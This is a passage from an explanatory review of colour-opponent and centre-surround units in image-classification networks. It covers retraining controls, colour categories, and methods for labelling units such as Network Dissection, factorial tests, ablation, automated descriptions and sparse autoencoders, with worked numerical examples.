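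The proportions of opponent units in each layer were nearly the same for CIELAB as for RGB. This is surprising because CIELAB makes opponency easy to produce. A unit with a single positive weight on the green-red channel is excited by red and inhibited by green without subtracting anything. Yet the units just after a narrow bottleneck became non-opponent, as they had with RGB, so they must have learned to offset the opposition in their input.

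These results suggest that an orange centre is better evidence that the photographs shaped a unit than a green centre inside a magenta ring, because the RGB coding favours green and magenta even without training. But the hue measurements used uniform fields, so they don't show whether either disc-and-ring arrangement would survive the same changes.

### Removing colour and scrambling it

Networks trained on greyscale photographs still developed spatially opponent units, distributed across the layers much as in networks trained on colour photographs. Harris and colleagues take this as a check on their method, since Lindsey and colleagues had already found centre-surround and edge filters in greyscale versions of the same design. The result shows that a network can learn to compare a centre with its surround for reasons unrelated to colour. A colour centre-surround unit may therefore be applying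 to colour an arrangement that is useful for light and dark.

In another experiment, Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the three colour channels of the input images, so that the values for red might appear in the green or blue channel. Most of the colour-opponent units disappeared, while the spatially opponent ones remained. The 2019 version of the study described the loss of colour opponency as complete.

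A short calculation shows why a unit would stop subtracting one channel from another. Suppose a unit has total weights $w_R$, $w_G$ and $w_B$. Over the six possible orders of the channels, each colour value meets each weight equally often, so the average response to a uniform colour is

$$\frac{w_R + w_G + w_B}{3}\,(R + G + B)$$

For a unit that computes $R - G$, the average is zero. The unit responds to red in one image and to green or blue in another, so its output is a poor guide to what the image contains. Only the total light $R + G + B$ is the same in every order, and a unit that computes it is not colour-opponent.

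Harris and colleagues suggest that opponent units normally help because each category has characteristic combinations of hue and spatial pattern. Shuffling prevents the network from linking particular RGB values to a particular category. As evidence, they report that the shuffled networks were generally less accurate than ordinary colour networks, and sometimes less so than greyscale ones.

However, shuffling leaves some colour information intact. A red spot on grey may become green or blue, but it remains a coloured spot on grey. A unit could detect this from the difference between the largest and smallest channel values, which shuffling does not change. Units that contrast colour with grey, like those in InceptionV1, could therefore still be useful, although the opponency test would miss them because it uses uniform colours.

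### Other photographs and other tasks

Changing the dataset altered both the number of opponent units and the hues they preferred. Harris and colleagues trained the same network design on house numbers, ImageNet, and a set of landscape and street scenes. But for ImageNet, they trained three networks instead of ten for each combination of bottleneck width and depth, and added a step that averages neighbouring responses before the final layers.

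| Training images | Image size (pixels) | Categories | Accuracy | Colour-opponent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 32 × 32 | 10 | Over 90% for the largest networks | Fewer than with CIFAR-10, and only slightly more common with a narrow bottleneck |
| ImageNet | 128 × 128 | 1,000 | 5% to 20% | Generally fewer than with CIFAR-10, and concentrated in the narrowest bottlenecks |
| Intel scenes | 128 × 128 | 6 | Up to 80% | Many more than with ImageNet, especially in the second layer |

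The house-number networks became accurate with few colour-opponent units. They still had many spatially opponent units in the second layer, which makes sense because recognising a digit depends on its outline, not its colour. However, house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both the task and the range of colours, so the experiment doesn't show which difference reduced the number of colour-opponent units.

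The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because the scarcity of opponent units may be due to poor learning rather than the photographs. The networks' accuracy of 5% to 20% was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the design did not fit the dataset properly. Larger images alone do not explain the shortage, since the scene networks used images of the same size, learned their task much better and had many more opponent units.

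A larger network helps to address this problem. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?*, placed a similar bottleneck in front of ResNet-50 and trained the whole network on ImageNet. Even a narrow bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. But with a single-unit bottleneck, neither the bottleneck nor the first layer of ResNet-50 contained any colour-opponent units, whereas nearly all single-unit bottlenecks in the small CIFAR-10 networks had been colour-opponent.

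Gradient-based images of the single-unit bottlenecks still looked roughly like a centre with a surround, but the units mostly preserved brightness and edges. Harris and colleagues presume that a network restricted to one channel handles ImageNet's wide range of colours better if that channel carries brightness. A centre-surround layout can therefore develop without colour opponency, and the same bottleneck can learn to compare colours in one setting and encode brightness in another.

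In another control, Harris and colleagues disrupted the spatial structure of photographs by cutting them into squares and shuffling the squares into mosaics. The proportions of spatially opponent and colour-opponent units in the second layer both fell moderately, by similar amounts. This suggests that the usefulness of comparing colours depends partly on how they are arranged. The effect should depend on the size of the squares, since a small spot can remain whole inside one while a larger disc is cut into pieces. Varying that size and then comparing the units' responses to discs and squares could test whether units acquire a preference for round shapes from intact round objects, which the opponency counts alone cannot show.

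### Colour categories and the training task

Changing the training photographs usually changes the task too. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022) keeps the photographs the same and changes the task, by training ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different labels. It studies colour categories, ranges of hue that the network treats as alike, much as people call many different hues "green".

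The researchers took a network trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object and replaced its output layer with a new one that classified colours, leaving all the other weights unchanged. Each training image contained the word "color" in a single hue on a grey background. The hues came from a few narrow bands spaced evenly round the hue circle. After training the new layer, they tested it on hues from the whole circle and recorded where its output switched from one band to the next.

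If the network represents hue as a smooth continuum, these borders should depend on the training bands. With bands centred on 0° and 60°, for example, the border should lie near 30°. Moving both bands by 20° should move it to about 50°. If the network already groups hues into categories, the border should stay where it is.

The researchers repeated the procedure with four to nine bands, using 150 positions for each number of bands, and trained 900 output layers in total. Many borders stayed in nearly the same place as the bands moved, and the combined results suggested seven categories. But the categories were not absolute. To measure how far the borders moved, the researchers compared the results with two simulations. The results overlapped 74% with one based on fixed categories and 48% with one in which the borders moved with the bands, and differed from both by a statistically significant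 amount.

A second method found similar borders without using the positions found by the first. A search program started with 100 random sets of seven borders and scored each set by how quickly a new output layer learned to group the hues between neighbouring borders. It kept the best sets, recombined them and repeated this for 40 generations. Across 12 runs, the borders mostly settled where the first method had put them, except for the one between green and turquoise. Ten people who matched colours on a tablet also showed broadly similar borders, although two of them were study authors.

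The researchers then trained a new ResNet-18 on the ImageNet photographs, but only to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. A few borders still stayed in place as the bands moved, but they no longer divided the hue circle into human-like categories. The design, colour coding and photographs were the same in both networks, so they cannot fully explain the categories in the object-trained network, and the task must also contribute.

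The number of labels fell from 1,000 to two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of object recognition. A network that makes a single distinction may retain less information about colour. Training one network on 1,000 object labels and another on 1,000 labels of a different kind would separate the effect of the task's subject from that of its level of detail. The photographs also appear to matter, because grouping ImageNet's colours by how often they occur partly reproduced the category borders. The categories may therefore be an efficient summary of the colours the network saw.

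The categories also influenced how the network handled shapes. In another experiment, the researchers trained a new output layer to recognise 14 kinds of drawn object, two per colour category, each filled with a colour from its own narrow band. Recognition stayed good when a drawing changed to another hue in the same category, but usually dropped sharply when the new hue was outside that category. Colour category could not distinguish the two kinds that shared it, so the network used shape to tell them apart.

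*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* supports the view that colour coding in deep layers develops because it helps with a task. But the categories it reports belong to the final layer as a whole, and a new output layer combines hundreds of units to find them. A network could have seven stable categories without a unit for each or any units that compare a centre with its surround.

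### Building hue equivariance into the design

Ordinary networks acquire hue equivariance only through training, but a designer can build it in by copying each filter and changing the hue of each copy.

The simplest version uses turns of 120°, which only reorder the channels. Suppose the network learns a filter with weights of 2, −1 and −1 on red, green and blue. The design then adds copies with the same weights in a different order:

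| Light in the window | Copy for red (2, −1, −1) | Copy for green (−1, 2, −1) | Copy for blue (−1, −1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Green | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Blue | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Shifting the hue of the image moves the responses from one copy to the next. If later layers treat the copies alike and the last step keeps only the largest response, the network gives the same answer for a red, green or blue version of an image. It could therefore recognise a car even if no car in its training images had that colour, but it could no longer use these hue differences to distinguish categories. A designer can keep that information by passing the identity of the responding copy to the final layer.

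If such a network is more accurate than an ordinary one when the hues of the test images shift, that would imply that ordinary training does not produce complete hue families, or that later layers use their members differently. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that rotating hues by 90° reduced accuracy more than removing colour altogether, which is evidence that ordinary networks depend on particular hues. This dependence does not make the units artefacts, because a unit for yellow can help a network recognise lemons even if training on the photographs does not produce a matching unit for blue.

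Built-in equivariance also differs from training on shuffled channels. Both can make a network less dependent on particular hues, but a network trained on shuffled channels loses most of its colour-opponent units, while the built-in design keeps them in several versions. If the built-in design improved performance, that would therefore suggest that comparing colours is useful even when the exact hues are unreliable. Hue families in a network with this design would not be evidence that they form naturally, because the designer put them there.

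### Do the units recur in newer networks?

Many newer convolutional networks use depthwise convolution, in which each filter is applied to only one channel of the previous layer and a separate step mixes the channels. *Neural Echos Depthwise Convolutional Filters Replicate Biological Receptive Fields* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained depthwise filters closely resemble receptive fields in the mammalian retina, where centre-surround cells are common. Initialising networks with filters modelled on those receptive fields also markedly improved their accuracy on ImageNet.

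The finding suggests that centre-surround layouts are not limited to older designs such as InceptionV1, but it does not show that the newer units compare colours. A depthwise filter cannot compare red with green if they arrive in separate channels. But if an earlier step has combined them into a redness channel, a centre-surround filter on that channel is a colour centre-surround unit. Researchers would need to trace which colours reach each filter before counting such units.

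Bianco's 2025 comparison found that many colour-selective features in vision transformers prefer two widely separated ranges of hue, but this does not show whether the preferences come from the photographs or the RGB coding. Training a transformer on images with their hues rotated by 90° could separate the two, because it would change the image data but not the RGB coding. The same experiment works with any network design.

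The training method may affect colour units in networks trained without labels. Many such methods randomly alter an image's colours and train the network to give similar outputs for the altered versions. This is a milder form of shuffling the channels, and it should discourage units that depend on an exact hue. In Bianco's comparison, the label-free DINOv2 models had a smaller share of colour-selective features than the other transformers, as expected. But the models also differed in other ways, so establishing whether the colour changes are the cause would require retraining the same model with and without them.

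## Testing whether a unit encodes a colour or a shape

Retraining a network can reveal where a unit's preference comes from, but researchers still have to decide whether to label the unit "red", "circle" or "red circle", which each describe a different response. The label may come from a person who looks at the images that activate the unit most strongly, a score against annotated photographs, or a language model's description. All three methods can wrongly give a unit a shape label when it responds only to a colour.

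### Scoring units against labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling of units. It introduced Broden, a collection of images labelled for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, such as red.

For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the collection. It marks the areas above that threshold and compares them with the areas that carry each label:

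$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Here $M$ is the marked area and $L$ is the labelled area, both totalled over the images. This overlap score (intersection over union) is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and it is assigned the label that gives that score.

Suppose a small collection has 100,000 positions, so a unit marks 500 of them.

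| Label | Positions with the label | Marked positions with the label | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5,000 | 400 | 400/5,100 = 0.078 |
| Strawberry | 300 | 100 | 100/700 = 0.143 |

The unit gets the label "strawberry", although 80% of the positions it marks are red and only 20% belong to strawberries. "Red" scores lower because the unit leaves 4,600 red positions unmarked, but it marks only 500 positions, so it could never cover them all. Even if all 500 were red, the score for "red" would be only 0.1.

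If a label covers a share $p$ of the pixels, and $p$ is larger than 0.5%, the highest possible score is about $0.005/p$. This falls below the 0.04 cut-off when $p$ exceeds 12.5%, so no unit can be labelled with a colour that covers more than that share of the pixels. The eleven colours divide all the pixels between them, so the average colour covers about 9%. Its highest possible score is 0.055, only slightly above the cut-off.

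Broden has no category for shapes, so a circle unit can only get the name of something round. One unit in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, responded to both jets and white ellipsoids, and no single Broden label describes that mixture. The score also ignores what surrounds the positions a unit marks. A unit for green anywhere and a unit for green spots on magenta both mark green positions, so both could be labelled "green".

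In AlexNet, colour and texture labels dominated the first two layers, while more object and part labels appeared in the fifth. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether each label described most of a unit's strongest image areas. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. Automatic labelling was therefore least reliable in the layers where colour labels were most common.

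The Circuits researchers had a similar complaint about Network Dissection's matches for InceptionV1. Many units in mixed3b looked to them like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection matched these units weakly to something else, often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. Unit 372 matched "cat" best, although it seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. As the strawberry example shows, this can happen when a rare object outscores a common property.

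*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the method that marks the top 1% of positions, which doubles the highest score a common colour can reach. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that classifies scenes, units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 of the 11 colours. A label with a low score can still be accurate. The unit labelled "airplane" scored only 0.09, but its peak response separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups.

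### The standard for curve detectors

The Circuits researchers required more evidence before calling ten units in mixed3b curve detectors. They separated four claims, each with a counterpart for a supposed red-disc unit.

| Claim | Main evidence for curve detectors | What a red-disc unit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: the curve itself causes the response | Feature visualisations, and maps of the earlier units behind each response | The response falls when only the colour changes, and when only the outline changes |
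| Generality: the unit responds to many kinds of curve | Drawn curves with different radii, colours and brightness | Red discs excite it at various sizes and on various backgrounds |
| Purity: the unit has no meaningful second function | Photographs from the whole range of responses, sorted by hand | Only red discs and near misses, such as red ovals, excite it |
| Family: the units together cover all orientations | Tuning curves for the whole group | Similar units respond to discs in other hues |

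The evidence for causality would be weaker for a colour unit, because feature visualisation can add colours and round off corners. Generality is also harder to establish, because a circular colour unit must be selective for both hue and outline while ignoring everything else, whereas a curve detector can ignore colour. Whether the unit belongs to a family matters least, since a red-disc unit could be real even if the network has no blue-disc unit.

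To test how purely one unit responds to curves, a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The images came from the whole range of the unit's responses. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of these activations had little to do with clear curves. When the researchers weighted each level of response by its size as well as its frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity.

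The same weighting could change the label of a colour unit. Suppose a unit responds at 10 to red discs, which fill 1% of positions, and at 1 to brownish patches, which fill 20%. The discs contribute $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ to its average output and the patches contribute $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. The images that activate the unit most strongly would all show red discs, but two thirds of its average output would come from brownish patches.

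### Varying colour and shape separately

A factorial test uses every combination of the properties in question. With two colours and two shapes, it needs four images. Suppose a unit responds at 8 to a red disc, 7 to a red square, 1 to a green disc and 1 to a green square. Three numbers summarise the result:

$$\text{colour effect} = \frac{8+7}{2} - \frac{1+1}{2} = 6.5$$

$$\text{shape effect} = \frac{8+1}{2} - \frac{7+1}{2} = 0.5$$

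$$\text{interaction} = (8-7) - (1-1) = 1$$

The interaction measures how much the preference for discs depends on colour. Here the unit responds more strongly to the disc than to the other shape, by 1, when both are red, and equally to both when they are green. It is a colour unit with hardly any preference for discs, even though the red disc produces the strongest response of the four images.

Other invented units produce different patterns:

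| Unit | Red disc | Red square | Green disc | Green square | Colour effect | Shape effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour unit | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Circle unit | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Mixed unit | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Red-disc unit | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

All four units respond equally to a red disc, so that image alone cannot distinguish them. The term "circular colour detector" fits only the red-disc unit, which responds only when the colour and the shape occur together. The mixed unit adds separate responses to red and to roundness.

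The ReLU can create an interaction that the weighted sum does not contain. Suppose the pre-activations for the four images, in the same order, are 3, 2, −2 and −3. The disc has an advantage of 1 in both colours, so the interaction is 0. The ReLU changes these values to 3, 2, 0 and 0, which makes the interaction 1. Experimenters should therefore calculate the effects from pre-activations and report the ReLU outputs separately.

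Two colours and two shapes are also too few to give a unit a general label, because it might respond more strongly to ovals than to discs, or to orange than to red. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) built a much larger image set for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They made 500 versions of each combination of eight shapes, ten object colours and eleven background colours, for a total of 440,000 images.

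They used these images to test CLIP's answers, not its units. They asked CLIP for the object's colour, and it was right 83% of the time when the object and background were both coloured. When the object was black, white or grey on a coloured background, CLIP was right 0.15% of the time and almost always gave the background's colour. Running the same images through individual units would show which respond to the object, the background or the shape.

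### Making the comparison fair

A disc and a square cannot have both the same area and the same length of edge. For a disc 20 pixels wide, three different squares could serve as the comparison:

| Shape | Width | Area | Edge length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 20 | 314 | 63 |
| Square of the same width | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Square of the same area | 17.7 | 314 | 71 |
| Square with the same edge length | 15.7 | 247 | 63 |

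A unit that adds up red light may respond most strongly to the widest square, while a unit that responds to edges may respond most strongly to the shape with more edges. Using all three squares, or a range of sizes, keeps the result from depending on the choice of one square.

Even when a disc and a square have equal areas, a unit may respond slightly more to the disc only because its receptive field is round. For example, an idealised unit might average redness over a round area 20 pixels wide. On a grey background, its response is 1 to a red disc that fills this area and 0.91 to a red square of the same area, because the square's corners fall outside. If the unit also subtracts the average redness in a surrounding ring of equal area, its response to the square falls to 0.82. The colour unit's drop from 8 to 7 is 12.5%, which is between the idealised drops of 9% and 18%, so explaining it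 does not require a mechanism for detecting circles.

Differences in lightness can look like a colour preference here too. Pure green has about 3.4 times the luminance of pure red, so a unit that responds to dark spots on white would appear to prefer red. Grey shapes with the same luminance as each colour would reveal this, as would lighter and darker versions of the red and green shapes.

A red disc on a cyan background also shows the unit cyan, so experimenters should keep the background fixed while they vary the shape, then repeat the test on other backgrounds. Comparing these responses with the response to each empty background shows how much the shape adds. Experimenters should also show the shapes at several positions and angles, since a square aligned with the pixel grid may excite a unit more than a tilted one.

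### Removing units

A unit could pass all these tests without influencing the network's answers. Bau and colleagues (2020) tested for influence by forcing chosen units in VGG-16 to output zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how accurately the network distinguished each of 365 kinds of scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts in the last convolutional layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 gave 77.7%. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so the ranking was not fitted to the test images.

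Removing the same 20 units lowered accuracy over all the categories only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. This contrast is relevant to an older dispute about whether selective units matter to a network's performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing units selective for one category did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also concluded that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalises. But if 365 categories are equally common, complete failure on one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, so the average can hide a serious loss in a single category.

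Bau and colleagues selected units by their effect on a category and not by their labels, so their results give no figure for colour units as a group. A direct test would remove the units with large colour effects and compare the losses for lemons, which colour helps to identify, with those for zebras. It would need two controls:

- Removing equally active units with no colour preference would show how much damage any removal does.
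- Repeating the test on greyscale images would show whether the network uses the colour units for something else, such as finding edges.

Setting a unit's output to zero is not always a neutral way to remove it. For InceptionV1's black-and-white detector, an output of zero signals that colour is present, so replacing the output with the unit's average would disturb the network less. A small drop in performance after removing units would not prove that the network ignores them, because other units may carry the same signal.

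Removing a unit also eliminates its colour and shape preferences together. To test whether later layers use the small preference for discs, an experimenter could show the network a red disc but change the unit's response from 8 to 7, its response to a red square. If the network's answers stay the same for many images, later layers make little use of the preference for discs, however important the unit's colour signal is.

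### Units that respond to colour words

Some units respond to a colour's name as well as its appearance. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a CLIP unit that responds to yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A test with coloured discs and squares would find the preference for yellow but miss the response to writing. Adding the word "yellow" in black letters would reveal that response.

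Arias and colleagues looked for such units throughout CLIP's image network, a convolutional design similar to ResNet. Their test images showed a colour word in letters of a second colour on a background of a third. Because the three colours always differed, "red" could enter an image in only one way at a time. They scored each unit for each colour label $c$ with

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

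where $w_j$ is the unit's response to image $j$ among its strongest images, and the upper sum includes only images with that label. If three images produce responses of 10, 8 and 6, and the first two have red letters, the score for red letters is $18/24 = 0.75$.

These scores separated four types of unit: those that respond to a colour, those that respond to any writing, those that respond to one colour word, and multimodal units that respond to a colour whether it appears as a word, in the lettering or in the background. Units for one colour word were more common in deeper layers. Multimodal colour units appeared in shallower layers, whereas earlier studies had found multimodal units only in deep ones.

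CLIP's answers would be a poor guide to these units. When Arias and colleagues asked for the colour of lettering on a white background, CLIP's answers matched the colour only 16.7% of the time and the written word 81.1% of the time. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, where CLIP was correct 20% of the time and SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, 5% to 6%. When they scrambled the letters into nonsense words, CLIP's answers matched the ink colour about 78% of the time. CLIP therefore encodes the ink colour, but a readable colour word usually outweighs it.

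Teker and colleagues also edited CLIP's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a whole image. Edits meant to change the word succeeded in every case, while edits meant to change the ink colour succeeded in 37%. They caution that their method probably underestimates the effect for ink colour if colour is spread widely through the embedding. The experiment does not show what any single unit contributes.

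### Automated descriptions

Newer systems propose a label, make images to test it and revise it. One example is LINE, which Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, describe as a loop:

1. A language model reads a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of it.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the unit's average response becomes the concept's score.
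4. The concept joins the list, and the loop repeats.

After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that summarises the best three. LINE then returns the concept with the highest score. Zaigrajew and colleagues contrast LINE with MAIA and OpenMAIA, in which a language model can also choose example images and edit existing ones. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar approach to visual neurons in monkeys and checks its descriptions with generated images.

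For the colour unit in the factorial example, LINE's rule would select "red disc", which scores 8, over "red square", which scores 7. The saved list would show that the scores are close, but the label alone would overstate the importance of shape. The generated pictures are not a controlled comparison either, because LINE's prompt specifies a "realistic photo" from varying angles and in varying light. A red disc could therefore become a plate, with its own shading and background. In one illustration, the language model generalises from strawberry and cherry to red fruit, which does not separate colour, roundness and kind of object.

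Zaigrajew and colleagues focused on deep layers and compared LINE with three other methods, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD. One measure, the AUC, is the chance that a picture of the label excites the unit more than a control picture, so guessing gives 0.5. Another is the correlation between the unit's responses to images and how well each image matches the label, measured with a SigLIP model. Each figure is an average over 100 units.

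| Network | AUC, LINE | AUC, other methods | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.081 | 0.033–0.066 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Places365 | 0.94 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.036 | 0.016–0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.64–0.79 | 0.026 | 0.007–0.023 |
| DINOv3, a newer transformer trained without labels | 0.94 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

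A software bug affected DnD's results on the two transformers. More puzzlingly, the AUCs look excellent while every correlation is below 0.1.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a reason to distrust the AUC, which failed at least one of two checks applied to 18 measures. One check randomly deletes half the instances of the correct concept to imitate a label that is too specific. The other adds false instances to imitate a label that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both.

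To see how this affects colour units, suppose that 10 of 1,000 images contain a red shape, five of them discs and five squares. Ten more contain blue shapes, and the rest are grey. A unit gives a response of 1 to every red shape and 0 to everything else.

| Label | AUC | Difference in average response | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red disc (too specific) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
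| Coloured shape (too general) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second column is the unit's average response to images that fit the label minus its average response to the others, a measure that also failed the checks. "Red disc" looks almost perfect by both the AUC and this difference, because the five red squares it omits are far outnumbered by hundreds of grey images. The overlap score, however, drops by half. A high AUC therefore does little to rule out that "circular colour detector" is also too narrow a label. Asking people whether a label fits a unit's strongest images doesn't detect labels that are too broad, since "coloured shape" fits every red image.

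The low correlations change the ranking of the methods, with DnD's labels correlating better than LINE's in both networks trained on Places365, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. They do not prove that LINE's labels are wrong, because SigLIP's judgements may be inaccurate and a short label may cover only part of what a unit does.

Any such score also depends on the test images. In the earlier example, where 95% of the red spots in the collection are round, "red" and "red disc" would score almost the same on every measure. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses mathematically when a label can be trusted and how stable it is when the image collection changes.

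### When one unit carries several signals

All these tests assume that the single unit is the right thing to label. Bau and colleagues checked this in 2017 by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, making each new unit a weighted mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it. Even so, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures do.

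Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that, of 50 units checked in CLIP's last convolutional layer, 76% were interpretable, 18% were polysemantic and 6% remained unexplained.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for clearer features in the network's first five layers. In symbols, each autoencoder approximates a layer's activity at one position as

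$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ lists the responses of the units, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across the units, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that pattern. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs, so features that share units could separate.

Gorton found that unit 44 in the second layer, which the Circuits researchers could not classify, splits into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Some of the layer's colour-contrast signal therefore lies outside the units that the inventory lists as colour units. Gorton also found curve features at angles that no single unit covered. A hue that appears to be missing from a family of centre-surround units might likewise be spread over several units, although Gorton's study does not show this.

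The mixed unit in the factorial table could be separated in this way. Its responses of 8, 5, 4 and 1 equal a constant 1, plus 4 if the shape is red and 3 if it is round. An autoencoder might find a colour feature and a shape feature, neither of which detects red discs in particular. The red-disc unit's responses of 8, 1, 1 and 1 cannot be divided this way, because redness and roundness have no effect without each other.

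The features still need testing because they depend on how the researcher trains the autoencoder. One InceptionV1 unit that responds to curves in two directions split into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which became weaker as Gorton increased the pressure to keep most features inactive. Gorton, who presents the work as a very early report of examples, tested the curve features with artificial curves but did not run an equivalent test with coloured discs and squares. For InceptionV1 as a whole, Bozoukov recommends automated interpretation, which would have the same problems labelling features as it has labelling units.

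Labelling a single unit makes sense when one description covers its responses from weak to strong. When the unit carries several signals, each feature needs its own label and its own factorial test. Removal experiments also become harder to interpret. Switching off unit 44 would remove brightness, colour and edge signals together, so the resulting loss would not measure the network's use of colour.
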